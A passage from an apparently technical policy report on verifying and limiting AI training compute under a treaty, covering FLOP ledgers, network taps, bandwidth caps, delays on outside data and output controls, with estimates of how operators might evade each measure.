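A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, so a dense model trained with 10³¹ FLOPs would have about 290 trillion weights and 5.8 quadrillion training tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, training would take 1.4 billion steps, which leaves 5.4 milliseconds per step in a three-month run. If the model has 100 blocks, each step involves 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the unavoidable delay in each multiplication, or 3.6 milliseconds per step, and adding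 accelerators doesn't reduce that delay.

These limits are too high to help with current thresholds. Utilisation starts to fall at a thousand times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that speculative changes, including faster growth in batch sizes, could raise the estimate by about three orders of magnitude. The calculation estimates the largest run that can finish on time, so it doesn't give a minimum amount of traffic for a smaller or slower run. A state could also accept low utilisation if it valued secrecy more than efficiency.

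### Reconstructing the total from snapshots

An earlier proposal for verifying training compute, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), relied on records from inside the accelerator. Each chip's firmware would occasionally log a copy of the weights in its HBM, and the developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each logged snapshot, the developer would have to produce the matching transcript, and the two sides would check that retraining from it leads to those weights. Once the verifier accepted the transcript, it could calculate the total number of operations from the model and the tokens it was trained on.

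Sampling makes this practical for a large run. As with the random memory queries, 300 inspections give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run that used 1% of the operator's chips. The inspectors must know about every chip the operator has, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips through the supply chain.

Unlike traffic, the snapshots of partly trained weights in Shavit's design are direct evidence of what was in memory. But the design depends on the manufacturer's firmware to record them accurately, and Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

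### The FLOP ledger

Petrie and Aarne's approach instead keeps a running total of operations as the work happens. They had in mind a developer who splits one large training run into parts and declares them as unrelated runs. Ordinary accounting can miss this because each declared run is below the limit. Their ledger attaches a count to the data, so a set of weights carries the count from earlier runs into the next one.

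The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator cuts the power to each accelerator and restores it, which clears the memory.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire ledger in front of the data. The ledger lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
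4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions it doesn't have. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping a separate count for each session prevents double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A.

| Event | With a single running total | With a ledger |
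|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
| B finishes its work | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has A: 2,000, B: 1,000, or 3,000 in total |

With a single total, A counts its own 2,000 FLOPs twice. In a training run, the same accelerators exchange results many thousands of times, so the error would soon be much larger than the real count.

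The ledger needs a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count for each session, so a cluster with a million sources needs about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. That is true for gradients, but the earlier example of text generation sends only 8 kilobytes at a time. A full ledger for just 72 accelerators takes up about 2 kilobytes, which would add a quarter to each exchange. A practical design would probably send only the entries that had changed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could also summarise the counts for groups of accelerators.

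During a long transfer, the accelerator may also keep computing after the ledger has left, and could add uncounted results to the end of the transfer. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the count for operations during the transfer, and stopping the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. The interlock can also hold back incoming data until the transfer ends. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because each interlock takes the maximum for a session instead of adding the counts.

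Switches that add up gradients need their own interlocks. Their output depends on data from several accelerators, so they have to decrypt the data, merge the ledgers and encrypt the result again.

An operator could save half-trained weights and bring them back into the cluster as "training data" to restart the operation count from zero. The interlock therefore records the size and hash of any data that arrives without a ledger, and an auditor has to confirm later that it was, for example, text written by people. Petrie and Aarne also consider delaying such data. Finished weights leave the cluster with a signed certificate containing the detailed ledger, so that a later run can include the earlier operations without counting any of them twice.

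The result is the number of operations that could have influenced the weights, which isn't quite the number used to train them. If an accelerator served customers for a month and then joined a training run without a restart, the ledger counts the whole month of work. But it omits work whose results never left an accelerator. Suppose 100 accelerators each write one sample solution to a problem and check it themselves, and only the ten that succeed send theirs on. The ledger omits the work of the other 90, although the European Commission's rules would count it.

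### The missing local count

The procedure begins with each interlock's count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne take this count as given, and the links don't supply it. The ledger keeps the count from being lost or counted twice as data moves around the cluster, but it can't correct a wrong count, so if every local count is a tenth of the true figure, the signed total will be too.

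*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls on-chip counting of operations the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals it reviews. A verifier can't reliably calculate the number of operations from the kernels that cross the host link instead, because it can't be sure that each kernel ran as written or how many times its loops repeated.

If the monitor has only the links and a clock, the safe choice for the local count is the accelerator's peak rate multiplied by the time since its last restart. The ledger is still useful with this crude figure because it shows which accelerators to include. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and 500 of them train a model for 30 days without receiving anything from the others. At the 8-bit peak rate, the whole data centre could have performed 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in that time, well above a 10²⁵ limit, but the 500 accelerators in the model's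 ledger could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴. If training started from random weights and all outside data has been explained, the verifier can conclude that the model is below the limit without knowing what any accelerator computed. The other 9,500 could still have trained a different model.

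## Accounting for workloads that never use the links

If the links carry almost no traffic for a month, the verifier can't tell whether the accelerator was idle or busy. But it can estimate how much the accelerator could have done, because HBM capacity limits the size of the model, and the accelerator's speed and the length of the month limit the number of operations.

### How large a model fits on one accelerator

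Training takes far more memory than serving. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the software keeps a two-byte copy of each weight for the multiplications, a two-byte gradient, a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, and two four-byte running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update. Together these take 16 bytes per weight, so a Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM has room to train a model with about 18 billion weights.

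Activations also take up memory. In the 8-billion-weight example, the input to each layer is 268 MB for a batch of 32,768 tokens. If the software stores only those inputs and recomputes the other activations in the backward pass, the 32 layers need about 8.6 GB. The rest of the training state takes up 128 GB, so the whole job fits easily.

The 16-byte figure is a convention. Some software stores the optimiser's averages in fewer bytes, or moves them to the CPU's memory, which sends them across the host link. A verifier should therefore treat 18 billion weights as a typical limit, not an absolute one.

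Serving a model requires memory only for its weights and attention cache. At four bits per weight, a Rubin GPU's 288 GB holds 576 billion weights, with no room left for the cache. Many capable models are smaller than that. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with about 117 billion weights released in August 2025, to run on a single 80 GB GPU. Marin 535B-A23B, a newer model from an open project that began at Stanford University, has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, its weights would take up 268 GB, leaving 20 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory for the cache.

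Other models need a few accelerators. NVIDIA's *Running Frontier-Class AI Models Across 8 NVIDIA DGX Spark Nodes* (2026) describes running such models on eight small desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Four Rubin GPUs have slightly more memory than all eight combined.

### How much one accelerator can compute in a year

An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs in a year. It would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the AI Act's threshold, so finishing in a year would take about 8,000 accelerators.

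Recent training runs suggest that this rate is realistic. According to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, the Marin project planned to train its model on 11 GB200 NVL72 racks for about three months, using 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for each of the 792 GPUs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model on B200s. The reported batch sizes and timings imply about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for each GPU while it was computing.

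Newer chips and lower-precision formats can be several times faster, which would shorten all the times in this section in proportion. A verifier who needs a firm upper limit should use the chip's peak rate.

The table applies the 6PD formula to several training runs. The 2- and 9-billion-weight models come from experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

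| Training run | FLOPs | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion weights on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 33 hours |
| 2 billion weights, 26 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 9 days |
| 9 billion weights, 141 billion tokens | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 7 months |
| Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 38 years |
| Marin 535B-A23B, 18.75 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 210 years |
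| A run at the AI Act's threshold | 10²⁵ | 800 years |

For a model trained from scratch, time is usually a tighter limit than memory. Training an 18-billion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight would take one accelerator just over three years. In one year, the accelerator could train a model with about 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens.

### Work that one accelerator can do alone

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, fits well. The 8-billion-weight model needs 128 GB to train every weight. If the operator trains only a LoRA adapter like the one described earlier, the main weights need no gradients or optimiser data, and the total falls to a little over 16 GB.

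One accelerator can also customise a much larger model by training an adapter. Lidin and colleagues used 14.8 billion tokens to turn Covenant-72B into a chat model. Training all 72 billion weights needs about 1.15 TB of memory, four times what a Rubin GPU has. With an adapter, the weights stay frozen and take up 144 GB at 16 bits, which fits on one GPU. The backward pass also needs less computation, because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, one accelerator would take about four months to train an adapter on the same number of tokens.

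A single accelerator can also generate a lot of text. In the earlier example, a B200 served a 70-billion-weight model to 32 users at once. If it used its memory bandwidth only as efficiently as the H100s that Adiletta and colleagues tested, it would produce about 18.5 billion tokens a year. An operator could use that text to answer customers or to provide synthetic training data for another model.

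Small experiments are less conspicuous than large training runs, but developers rely on them. According to Huxiu, the Marin team first trained models of four sizes, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, to predict how the full model would behave. The gradients grew abnormally in these tests, and the team changed the training method before the main run. The tests took about 1% of the main run's computation, or roughly two years' work for one accelerator. At 16 bytes per weight, the largest test model would need 443 GB, too much for one Rubin GPU, but the smallest would fit easily.

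None of this work requires accelerators to communicate, so 1,000 of them can do 1,000 times as much as one. In a year, 1,000 isolated B200s could generate 18.5 trillion tokens, almost as many as Marin planned to train on. Quiet links therefore limit the size of any one model, but not the total amount of work the accelerators can do.

A treaty may not need to account for every workload that never uses the links. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A treaty that restricts fine-tuning or the use of a dangerous model can't exclude small jobs so easily.

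### Why frontier pretraining needs constant exchange

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. By the 16-byte rule, pretraining a model with a trillion weights takes 16 TB of memory, which is too much for 55 Rubin GPUs to hold. Once the developer divides the model among accelerators, the accelerators have to exchange activations or weights throughout every training step.

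Even a model that fits on one accelerator would take too long to train there at frontier scale, so thousands of accelerators have to train it in parallel. They normally combine their gradients at every step. If they never did, a year of training on 8,000 accelerators would produce 8,000 different small models.

Lidin and colleagues write that leading developers still mostly communicate at every training step and therefore build clusters of thousands of accelerators with fast connections. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, gives interconnect bottlenecks as one reason people had thought it infeasible to pretrain a trillion-parameter model on shared public computers.

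### Training with infrequent exchanges

Researchers have found ways to exchange data much less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which divides the accelerators into groups called learners. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Every learner starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the text for H steps.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives one number per weight.
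3. The learners average these differences.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the original weights, and every learner continues from the result.

The learners exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that this reduces communication by roughly a factor of H but makes the learners' work harder to combine well. Douillard and colleagues found that the learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. With 16 learners, the average is about a quarter as large as a typical update. They corrected for this by averaging the size and direction of the updates separately.

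Decoupled DiLoCo also spreads the exchange over time. It divides the weights into 24 parts and exchanges one part at each step, while the learners keep computing. If each learner were a single accelerator training the 8-billion-weight model, each would send about 0.67 GB per step, compared with almost 32 GB in the ring method. Storing each number in the updates in four bits instead of 16 reduces the data further. In one test, this increased the model's error by only 0.09%. At two bits, the error rose by 32%.

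Lidin and colleagues did manage with two bits per value by sending only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each learner records the values it left out and adds them to later updates. The values sent and their positions total about 2 GB per learner for each exchange. Ordinary data parallelism would send about 288 GB at every step, or 8.6 TB over the 30 steps between exchanges.

| Run | Size | Learners | Exchange | Measured result |
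|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14, with eight H100s each | Every 100 steps | 8.3 minutes of communication per 38 minutes of computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20, with at least eight B200s each | Every 30 steps | 70 seconds of communication per 20 minutes of computing |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality test | 9 billion weights, 141 billion tokens | 8 | One part in 24 at each step | Matched data parallelism |
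| Decoupled DiLoCo, speed test | 12 billion weights | 8, in different parts of the US | One part in 24 at each step | About as fast as in one data centre |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, and its learners communicated over ordinary internet connections. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models were trained on different data with different methods.

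The reported communication time of 70 seconds also calls for some caution. Lidin and colleagues give it for connections of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. At that speed, a 2 GB upload alone would take more than two minutes. The figure would make more sense if the limit applied to each of a learner's eight GPUs, but the paper applies it to each node.

In the Decoupled DiLoCo speed test, ordinary data parallelism was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same long-distance links. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a real project would arrange for more bandwidth. They got their results for clusters of more than a million chips by simulating failures on a system of roughly a thousand real chips. In tests with a 2-billion-weight model, quality fell slightly when they went from eight learners to 16, although they expect a smaller drop with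 larger models.

How much a monitor misses depends on where it is. A monitor at the edge of a Covenant-72B learner would record 2 GB leaving about every 21 minutes. Inside the learner, eight B200s split the weights, gradients and optimiser data among themselves, so they exchanged large amounts of data at every step. A monitor interposed on each GPU's NVLink connection would record that traffic. It would miss most of the traffic only if each learner were a single accelerator, which would limit the model to about 18 billion weights.

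None of these runs approaches the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the AI Act's compute threshold. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per chip, one such site alone could reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in about two months, or 10²⁶ in 19 months.

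### A rack or pod as the boundary

If the verifier puts a secure enclosure around a whole rack or pod (a larger group of connected accelerators), or relies on network taps outside it, everything inside that rack or pod counts as internal. The next table repeats the calculation for these larger boundaries, still at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for each accelerator.

| Boundary | Total HBM | Largest model in training | FLOPs per year | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
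|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 18 billion weights | 1.3 × 10²² | 8,000 years |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 21 TB | 1.3 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 110 years |
| Planned NVL576 rack | 150 TB | 9.4 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 14 years |
| Pod of 9,000 TPUs with 216 GB each | 1.9 PB | 120 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |

A single rack has enough memory to pretrain a very large model, but training would be slow. Marin's model needs about 8.6 TB by the 16-byte rule, which fits in the 13.5 TB of one GB200 rack. The project planned to use 11 racks for three months, so one rack would take nearly three years.

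The memory figure for the NVL576, a rack of NVIDIA's future Rubin Ultra accelerators, comes from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). Cankaya writes that this rack could pretrain a model that counts as frontier today, but doesn't calculate how long it would take. The table's estimate of 14 years is probably too long, because it treats each of the 576 units as no faster than a current GPU. When NVIDIA announced the rack in 2025, it advertised 5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit FLOPs per second. At half that speed, the rack would perform 10²⁶ FLOPs in about 15 months, so Cankaya's claim is plausible if the operator can wait that long.

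The problem already exists for Google's hardware. Cankaya notes that TPU pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, so a frontier training run could finish without sending any traffic across a tap between pods. The table supports this, since a pod of 9,000 could reach 10²⁶ FLOPs in less than a year even at the modest rate assumed here.

### Where network taps can go

Cankaya compares taps at several levels of a data centre's network. A tap records the traffic at its own level and anything passing through to a higher one, but misses traffic that stays below it. The cost estimates in the table include parts but exclude the seals and guards that prevent an operator from bypassing the taps.

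| Position | What a tap there can record | Cost as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Prompts, replies, software, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Loading of models and training data, saved copies of a model | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links among accelerators | Gradients, activations and attention caches that leave a server or rack | 0.2–1.5% |
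| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges among the rack's accelerators | No estimate, but probably costly |

Traffic at the edge is light. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a language model at full capacity produce 385,000 tokens per second. Even at 250 bytes of text and formatting per token, that is less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle.

The traffic between groups of accelerators is too heavy to store. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter, which diverts a small part of the light, on every optical link. The verifier would record one link at a time, chosen at random so that the operator can't predict which. A captured block of gradients or activations is distinctive enough that the verifier can check it against the declared work by rerunning part of that work.

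Passive splitters don't work on copper, which carries the NVLink traffic inside NVIDIA's racks. A device has to convert the electrical signal to digital data and send it on again. The NVLink switch could copy a sample of its traffic to a monitor, which wouldn't slow the live connection but would require NVIDIA to modify the switch chip. Alternatively, the link could include a retimer, a chip that cleans up and repeats the signal. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and the delay will probably be longer on faster links. Retimer makers would also have to add an output for the monitor. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

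TPU pods use optical fibre for many of their internal links, but those links are also hard to tap. Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre and directs it with optical switches, and the parts this requires already use up much of the signal strength that a splitter would need.

As racks grow, more of the exchanges within a model will stay on copper. Cankaya therefore expects verifiers to rely more on the edge and the storage network, unless manufacturers help them monitor inside the rack. An interposed monitor on every accelerator's links would solve this problem, but it would also need manufacturers' help.

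### What the monitor still records

A monitor that covers the whole boundary can record what goes in, wherever that boundary is. An operator has to load an existing model to fine-tune or serve it. A model trained from scratch can start from a short seed, but its training text usually has to come from outside. The year-long run on one accelerator uses 200 billion tokens, which take up 800 GB at four bytes each. The HBM can't hold that much, so the text has to keep arriving during the year, at an average of about 25 kilobytes per second.

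Cankaya points out that storage taps can help detect an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared one. If there are drives inside the boundary, the model may also have been loaded long before the work began.

The monitor also records elapsed time with its own clock. If a rack of 72 accelerators restarted with empty memory and drives 30 days ago, it could have performed about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs since then at the rate used here. Even at ten times that rate, the total would be far below the AI Act's threshold.

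A useful result eventually has to leave the boundary. To use a new 10-billion-weight model elsewhere, the operator must send out about 20 GB at 16 bits per weight. If the operator serves the model from inside the boundary, the answers must leave instead. A B200 that generates synthetic data for a year produces about 74 GB of tokens. But the output can be tiny compared with the work behind it. A month-long experiment comparing two training methods may produce a single useful number, which crosses the host link as four bytes.

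## Enforcing rules through the links alone

A monitor that can block traffic can control which accelerators work together, how fast they exchange data, when outside data reaches them and how much data leaves. It can do this even though a verifier can only guess at the work inside an accelerator when its links are quiet. The table lists four rules that require only these controls.

| Rule | What it constrains | What it leaves free | Legitimate work it harms |
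|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on which accelerators may exchange data | Jobs that need more accelerators than the limit | Any number of separate smaller jobs | Large scientific simulations, replacement of failed accelerators |
| Bandwidth cap between groups | Training one model across several groups | Serving text, training within one group | Generating images and video, changing models often |
| Delay on outside data | Joining separate runs into one larger run | Each run by itself | Chat, and anything else that needs fresh data |
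| Limit on output volume | Copying weights out, large-scale use of results elsewhere | Work with small results, or results that stay inside | Generating images and video, backups, sharing models between sites |

### Limits on which accelerators may exchange data

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two forms of this limit. The first is a fixed set, in which each accelerator can exchange data at high speed only with the others in its pod. The second is an adjustable cap on the number of partners, which a regulator sets and can change later. Under this cap, each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other accelerator before exchanging data with it.

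Encryption can enforce either form. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which devices need to send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor at each device asks an outside authority for permission to send to the devices on its list. The authority returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys.
3. The guarantee processor generates a random key, encrypts it so that only the approved recipients can read it, and sends it to them.
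4. It uses that key to encrypt everything its accelerator sends.

An operator can still run a cable to an unapproved accelerator, but that accelerator will receive only ciphertext. The authority learns which devices form a cluster but nothing about their work. It can also attach a time or bandwidth limit to its approval. In a decentralised version, the guarantee processors look up the public keys in a local table, so nobody has to approve the cluster.

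Capping the number of partners each accelerator can have doesn't limit the size of a cluster. Google connects its TPUs in a grid, where each chip exchanges data directly with only a few neighbours, yet thousands of them can train one model by passing data from neighbour to neighbour. So the authority has to examine the whole declared network and refuse any connected group larger than the limit, which rules out the decentralised version.

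An attacker also doesn't need to break many devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. This matters most when each enclosure is hard to break, because the attacker has to break only a few.

A fixed set of accelerators gradually shrinks if failed hardware can't be replaced. Large clusters need frequent attention, as Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run showed with its 466 interruptions. Allowing replacements requires a secure way to change the set's membership, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists as an open question.

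A membership limit restricts the speed of a training run, so a firm limit on the run's total computation also requires a time limit. If each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, 128 accelerators would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs. At the H100's 8-bit peak rate, they could do it in 15 months. Even that is slow enough that a treaty might leave such groups alone. Petrie and colleagues' interim report suggests exempting small clusters from all other rules, provided their accelerators can communicate with outside ones only at very low bandwidth. Small users would then not have to describe their work in a form that a guarantee processor can check.

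### Bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap relies on gradients being much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart worked through an example with pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. In data-parallel training, each pod must send and receive about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. They estimated that a pod serving the model could process 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this takes 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

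They then assumed that a developer trying to evade the cap could reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 from exchanging gradients less often and another factor of 100 from compression. This leaves 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) would let the prompts through but make the training run about 100 times slower.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the case for caps is weaker because distributed training now needs about 100 times less bandwidth. This objection works against a mild cap, but Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a reduction of about 10,000-fold. Covenant-72B, the largest run with infrequent exchanges described earlier, achieved a reduction of roughly 2,000-fold on their measure. At 1 megabit per second, each of its 2 GB uploads would take 4.4 hours, compared with 20 minutes of computing between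 exchanges. The run would therefore take about 13 times as long, unless the developer found a way to exchange even less data. That is still a large slowdown, but far below the 100-fold slowdown intended for the larger model.

Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, so Scher and Thiergart checked it separately. Suppose an operator claims to be serving text from 128 pods but is using them as stages to train one enormous model. If the model represents each token with 5,000 two-byte numbers, the cap lets only 12.5 tokens per second pass between stages. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, but training on a trillion tokens would still take 25 years.

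The cap is harder to reconcile with efficient serving. Cankaya cites figures from DeepSeek, whose eight-GPU servers each process an average of 73,700 prompt tokens per second or generate 14,800 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, a pod of 16 such servers would need 2.5 MB/s for prompts, which is 20 times the proposed cap, or 0.5 MB/s for answers, which is four times the cap. Raising the cap to 2.5 MB/s in both directions would accommodate these rates, but it would also reduce the slowdown in Scher and Thiergart's training example from 100-fold to about fivefold.

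Scher and Thiergart also suggest separate caps for incoming and outgoing data, which would help because a pod in a data-parallel run has to send gradients as well as receive them. An outgoing cap of 0.5 MB/s would keep the slowdown at about 26-fold, no matter how fast prompts could arrive. Scher and Thiergart also expect tokens could be compressed well below 17 bits. Operators would at least have to strip the formatting that normally surrounds each token, which can take up 200 bytes, and add it back outside the pod.

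Images and video are a bigger problem. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

Loading a model also becomes impractical, since Llama 3.1 would take 75 days to load into a pod at 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. If the switch opened the link in both directions, pods could use that time to exchange full-size updates. They would have to train for nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. Still, a switch that allowed full speed only for incoming data would be safer.

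Inspectors could check the switch with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing any code or weights. They would also have to make sure nobody had hidden a radio in the pod, because a link as fast as a 5G phone's would have hundreds of times the permitted bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole approach as highly feasible within two years.

The main concern for the future is synthetic data. If developers use most of their computation to generate training examples and relatively little to update weights, a cap that permits serving will also permit most of what training requires.

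### Delays on outside data

The FLOP ledger relies on audits to stop an operator from bringing saved weights back as outside data and restarting the count. Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period instead, which wouldn't require anyone to read the data. The interlock would admit outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain could show that its hash existed some months earlier.

In the paper's example, the hardware stops every run at 10²⁶ FLOPs and outside data has to wait three months. An operator needs ten runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOPs, which the paper says would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the waits total 27 months, plus training time.

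The delay works only if something else stops each run at the limit. A monitor on the links could use the accelerators' peak rate and its own clock to set a safe stopping time, or use the FLOP ledger if it had a reliable local count. The monitor must also ensure that stopping a run clears the memory and drives inside the boundary. Otherwise the weights can stay there, and the next run can start from them immediately.

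Petrie and Aarne suggest that much shorter delays, perhaps only seconds, could slow an operator who splits a run between clusters working in parallel. This is true if the clusters exchange gradients at every step. With the 6.2-second steps of Llama 3.1, a ten-second delay per step would make training about 2.6 times slower. But Covenant-72B's learners exchanged data only about every 21 minutes, so the same delay would have slowed them by less than 1%. It would take delays of hours to slow that kind of training substantially.

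The interlock needs storage for the waiting data. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one network card in a GB200 tray, five seconds of traffic is 250 GB.

Even a few seconds' delay is annoying in a chat service, and a delay of months would make the service impossible. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data through immediately, as long as the interlock logs them so that they can't add up unnoticed. The allowance has to be very small, because even one kilobyte per second comes to 31.5 GB in a year, about twice the size of the 8-billion-weight model from earlier examples. Larger amounts could skip the wait if an auditor had already certified them.

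### Limits on output volume

A limit on outgoing data can make it slow to steal a model or move it to another site, but the limit must be much stricter than one meant to slow training. Scher and Thiergart note that a ten-hour wait for each exchange of gradients might deter a developer, but a thief would accept the same wait for a finished model.

At 1 megabit per second, copying out the full Llama 3.1 model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per weight and repair some of the damage with further training. That would shrink Llama 3.1 to about 51 GB, which would take less than five days to copy out.

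In a large data centre, legitimate output soon exceeds the size of any model. Cankaya's example is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that generates 100 million tokens per second. At 17 bits each, these tokens add up to a terabyte in less than 80 minutes. A volume limit low enough to protect a one-terabyte model for a year would shut down nearly all of the service. The verifier therefore has to consider what the outgoing data is as well as its volume.

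### Accounting for every byte

If the verifier can explain every byte that leaves a data centre, the results of hidden computation cannot get out. Cankaya's version of this rule lets users send in anything, but requires all output to follow from those inputs and the cluster's declared state. The verifier can check this by rerunning declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a device for collecting the evidence. It sits at the edge of the data centre, typically just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet. The process has five steps:

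1. The device rewrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to hide information. Where it needs random values, both sides contribute to them, so neither controls the result.
2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.
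4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

For example, suppose the device hashes packets in groups of 150, each packet carries one token, and the cluster sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator must supply both prompts, both answers, and a record of where the group begins and ends.

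Larger groups also help protect the operator's privacy. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use the results to read the operator's text. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

Storing the outgoing traffic is affordable. 100,000 GPUs serving text at full capacity would send out an estimated 40 GB/s in a very wasteful format, or about 1,260 petabytes in a year. The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The same method wouldn't work on NVLink, whose traffic is too heavy to store.

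The design depends on large assumptions. Every wire out of the building must pass through the device, and guards, cameras or other physical measures must rule out hidden transmitters. The operator must keep all the data, and the secure facility must be able to reproduce the original outputs. Cankaya and colleagues mainly consider text services for outside customers, where the outputs are at least as large as the inputs. They haven't built the device, though similar equipment already monitors stock exchanges and military networks.

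The device doesn't look for undeclared data centres, judge whether declared work is legal, or limit hidden instructions that enter in prompts or files. Other measures have to handle these problems. Some outgoing data, such as temperature readings, can't be reproduced from the inputs, so separate rules have to restrict it.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful checks would also give the verifier confidence that no hidden workload ran, because the cluster wouldn't have had time for one. This follows only if the declared work filled the cluster's capacity, since rerunning declared work can't reveal anything else that ran. They acknowledge elsewhere that detecting hidden work with a very small result requires a separate check on how fully the accelerators were used.

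### How much could still get out

No filter can remove every opportunity to hide information. Cankaya roughly estimates that, even with strict controls, about 100 bits per second of unexplained data could still leave a 100,000-GPU data centre, or 394 MB in a year. Cankaya calls the numbers behind this estimate "informed guesses at best", since there was no public data on the traffic at the edge of such a data centre, and considers measuring the true figure the most important open question about taps at the edge.

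At that rate, the time needed to get something out depends mainly on whether it is text or a model.

| Hidden result | Size | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
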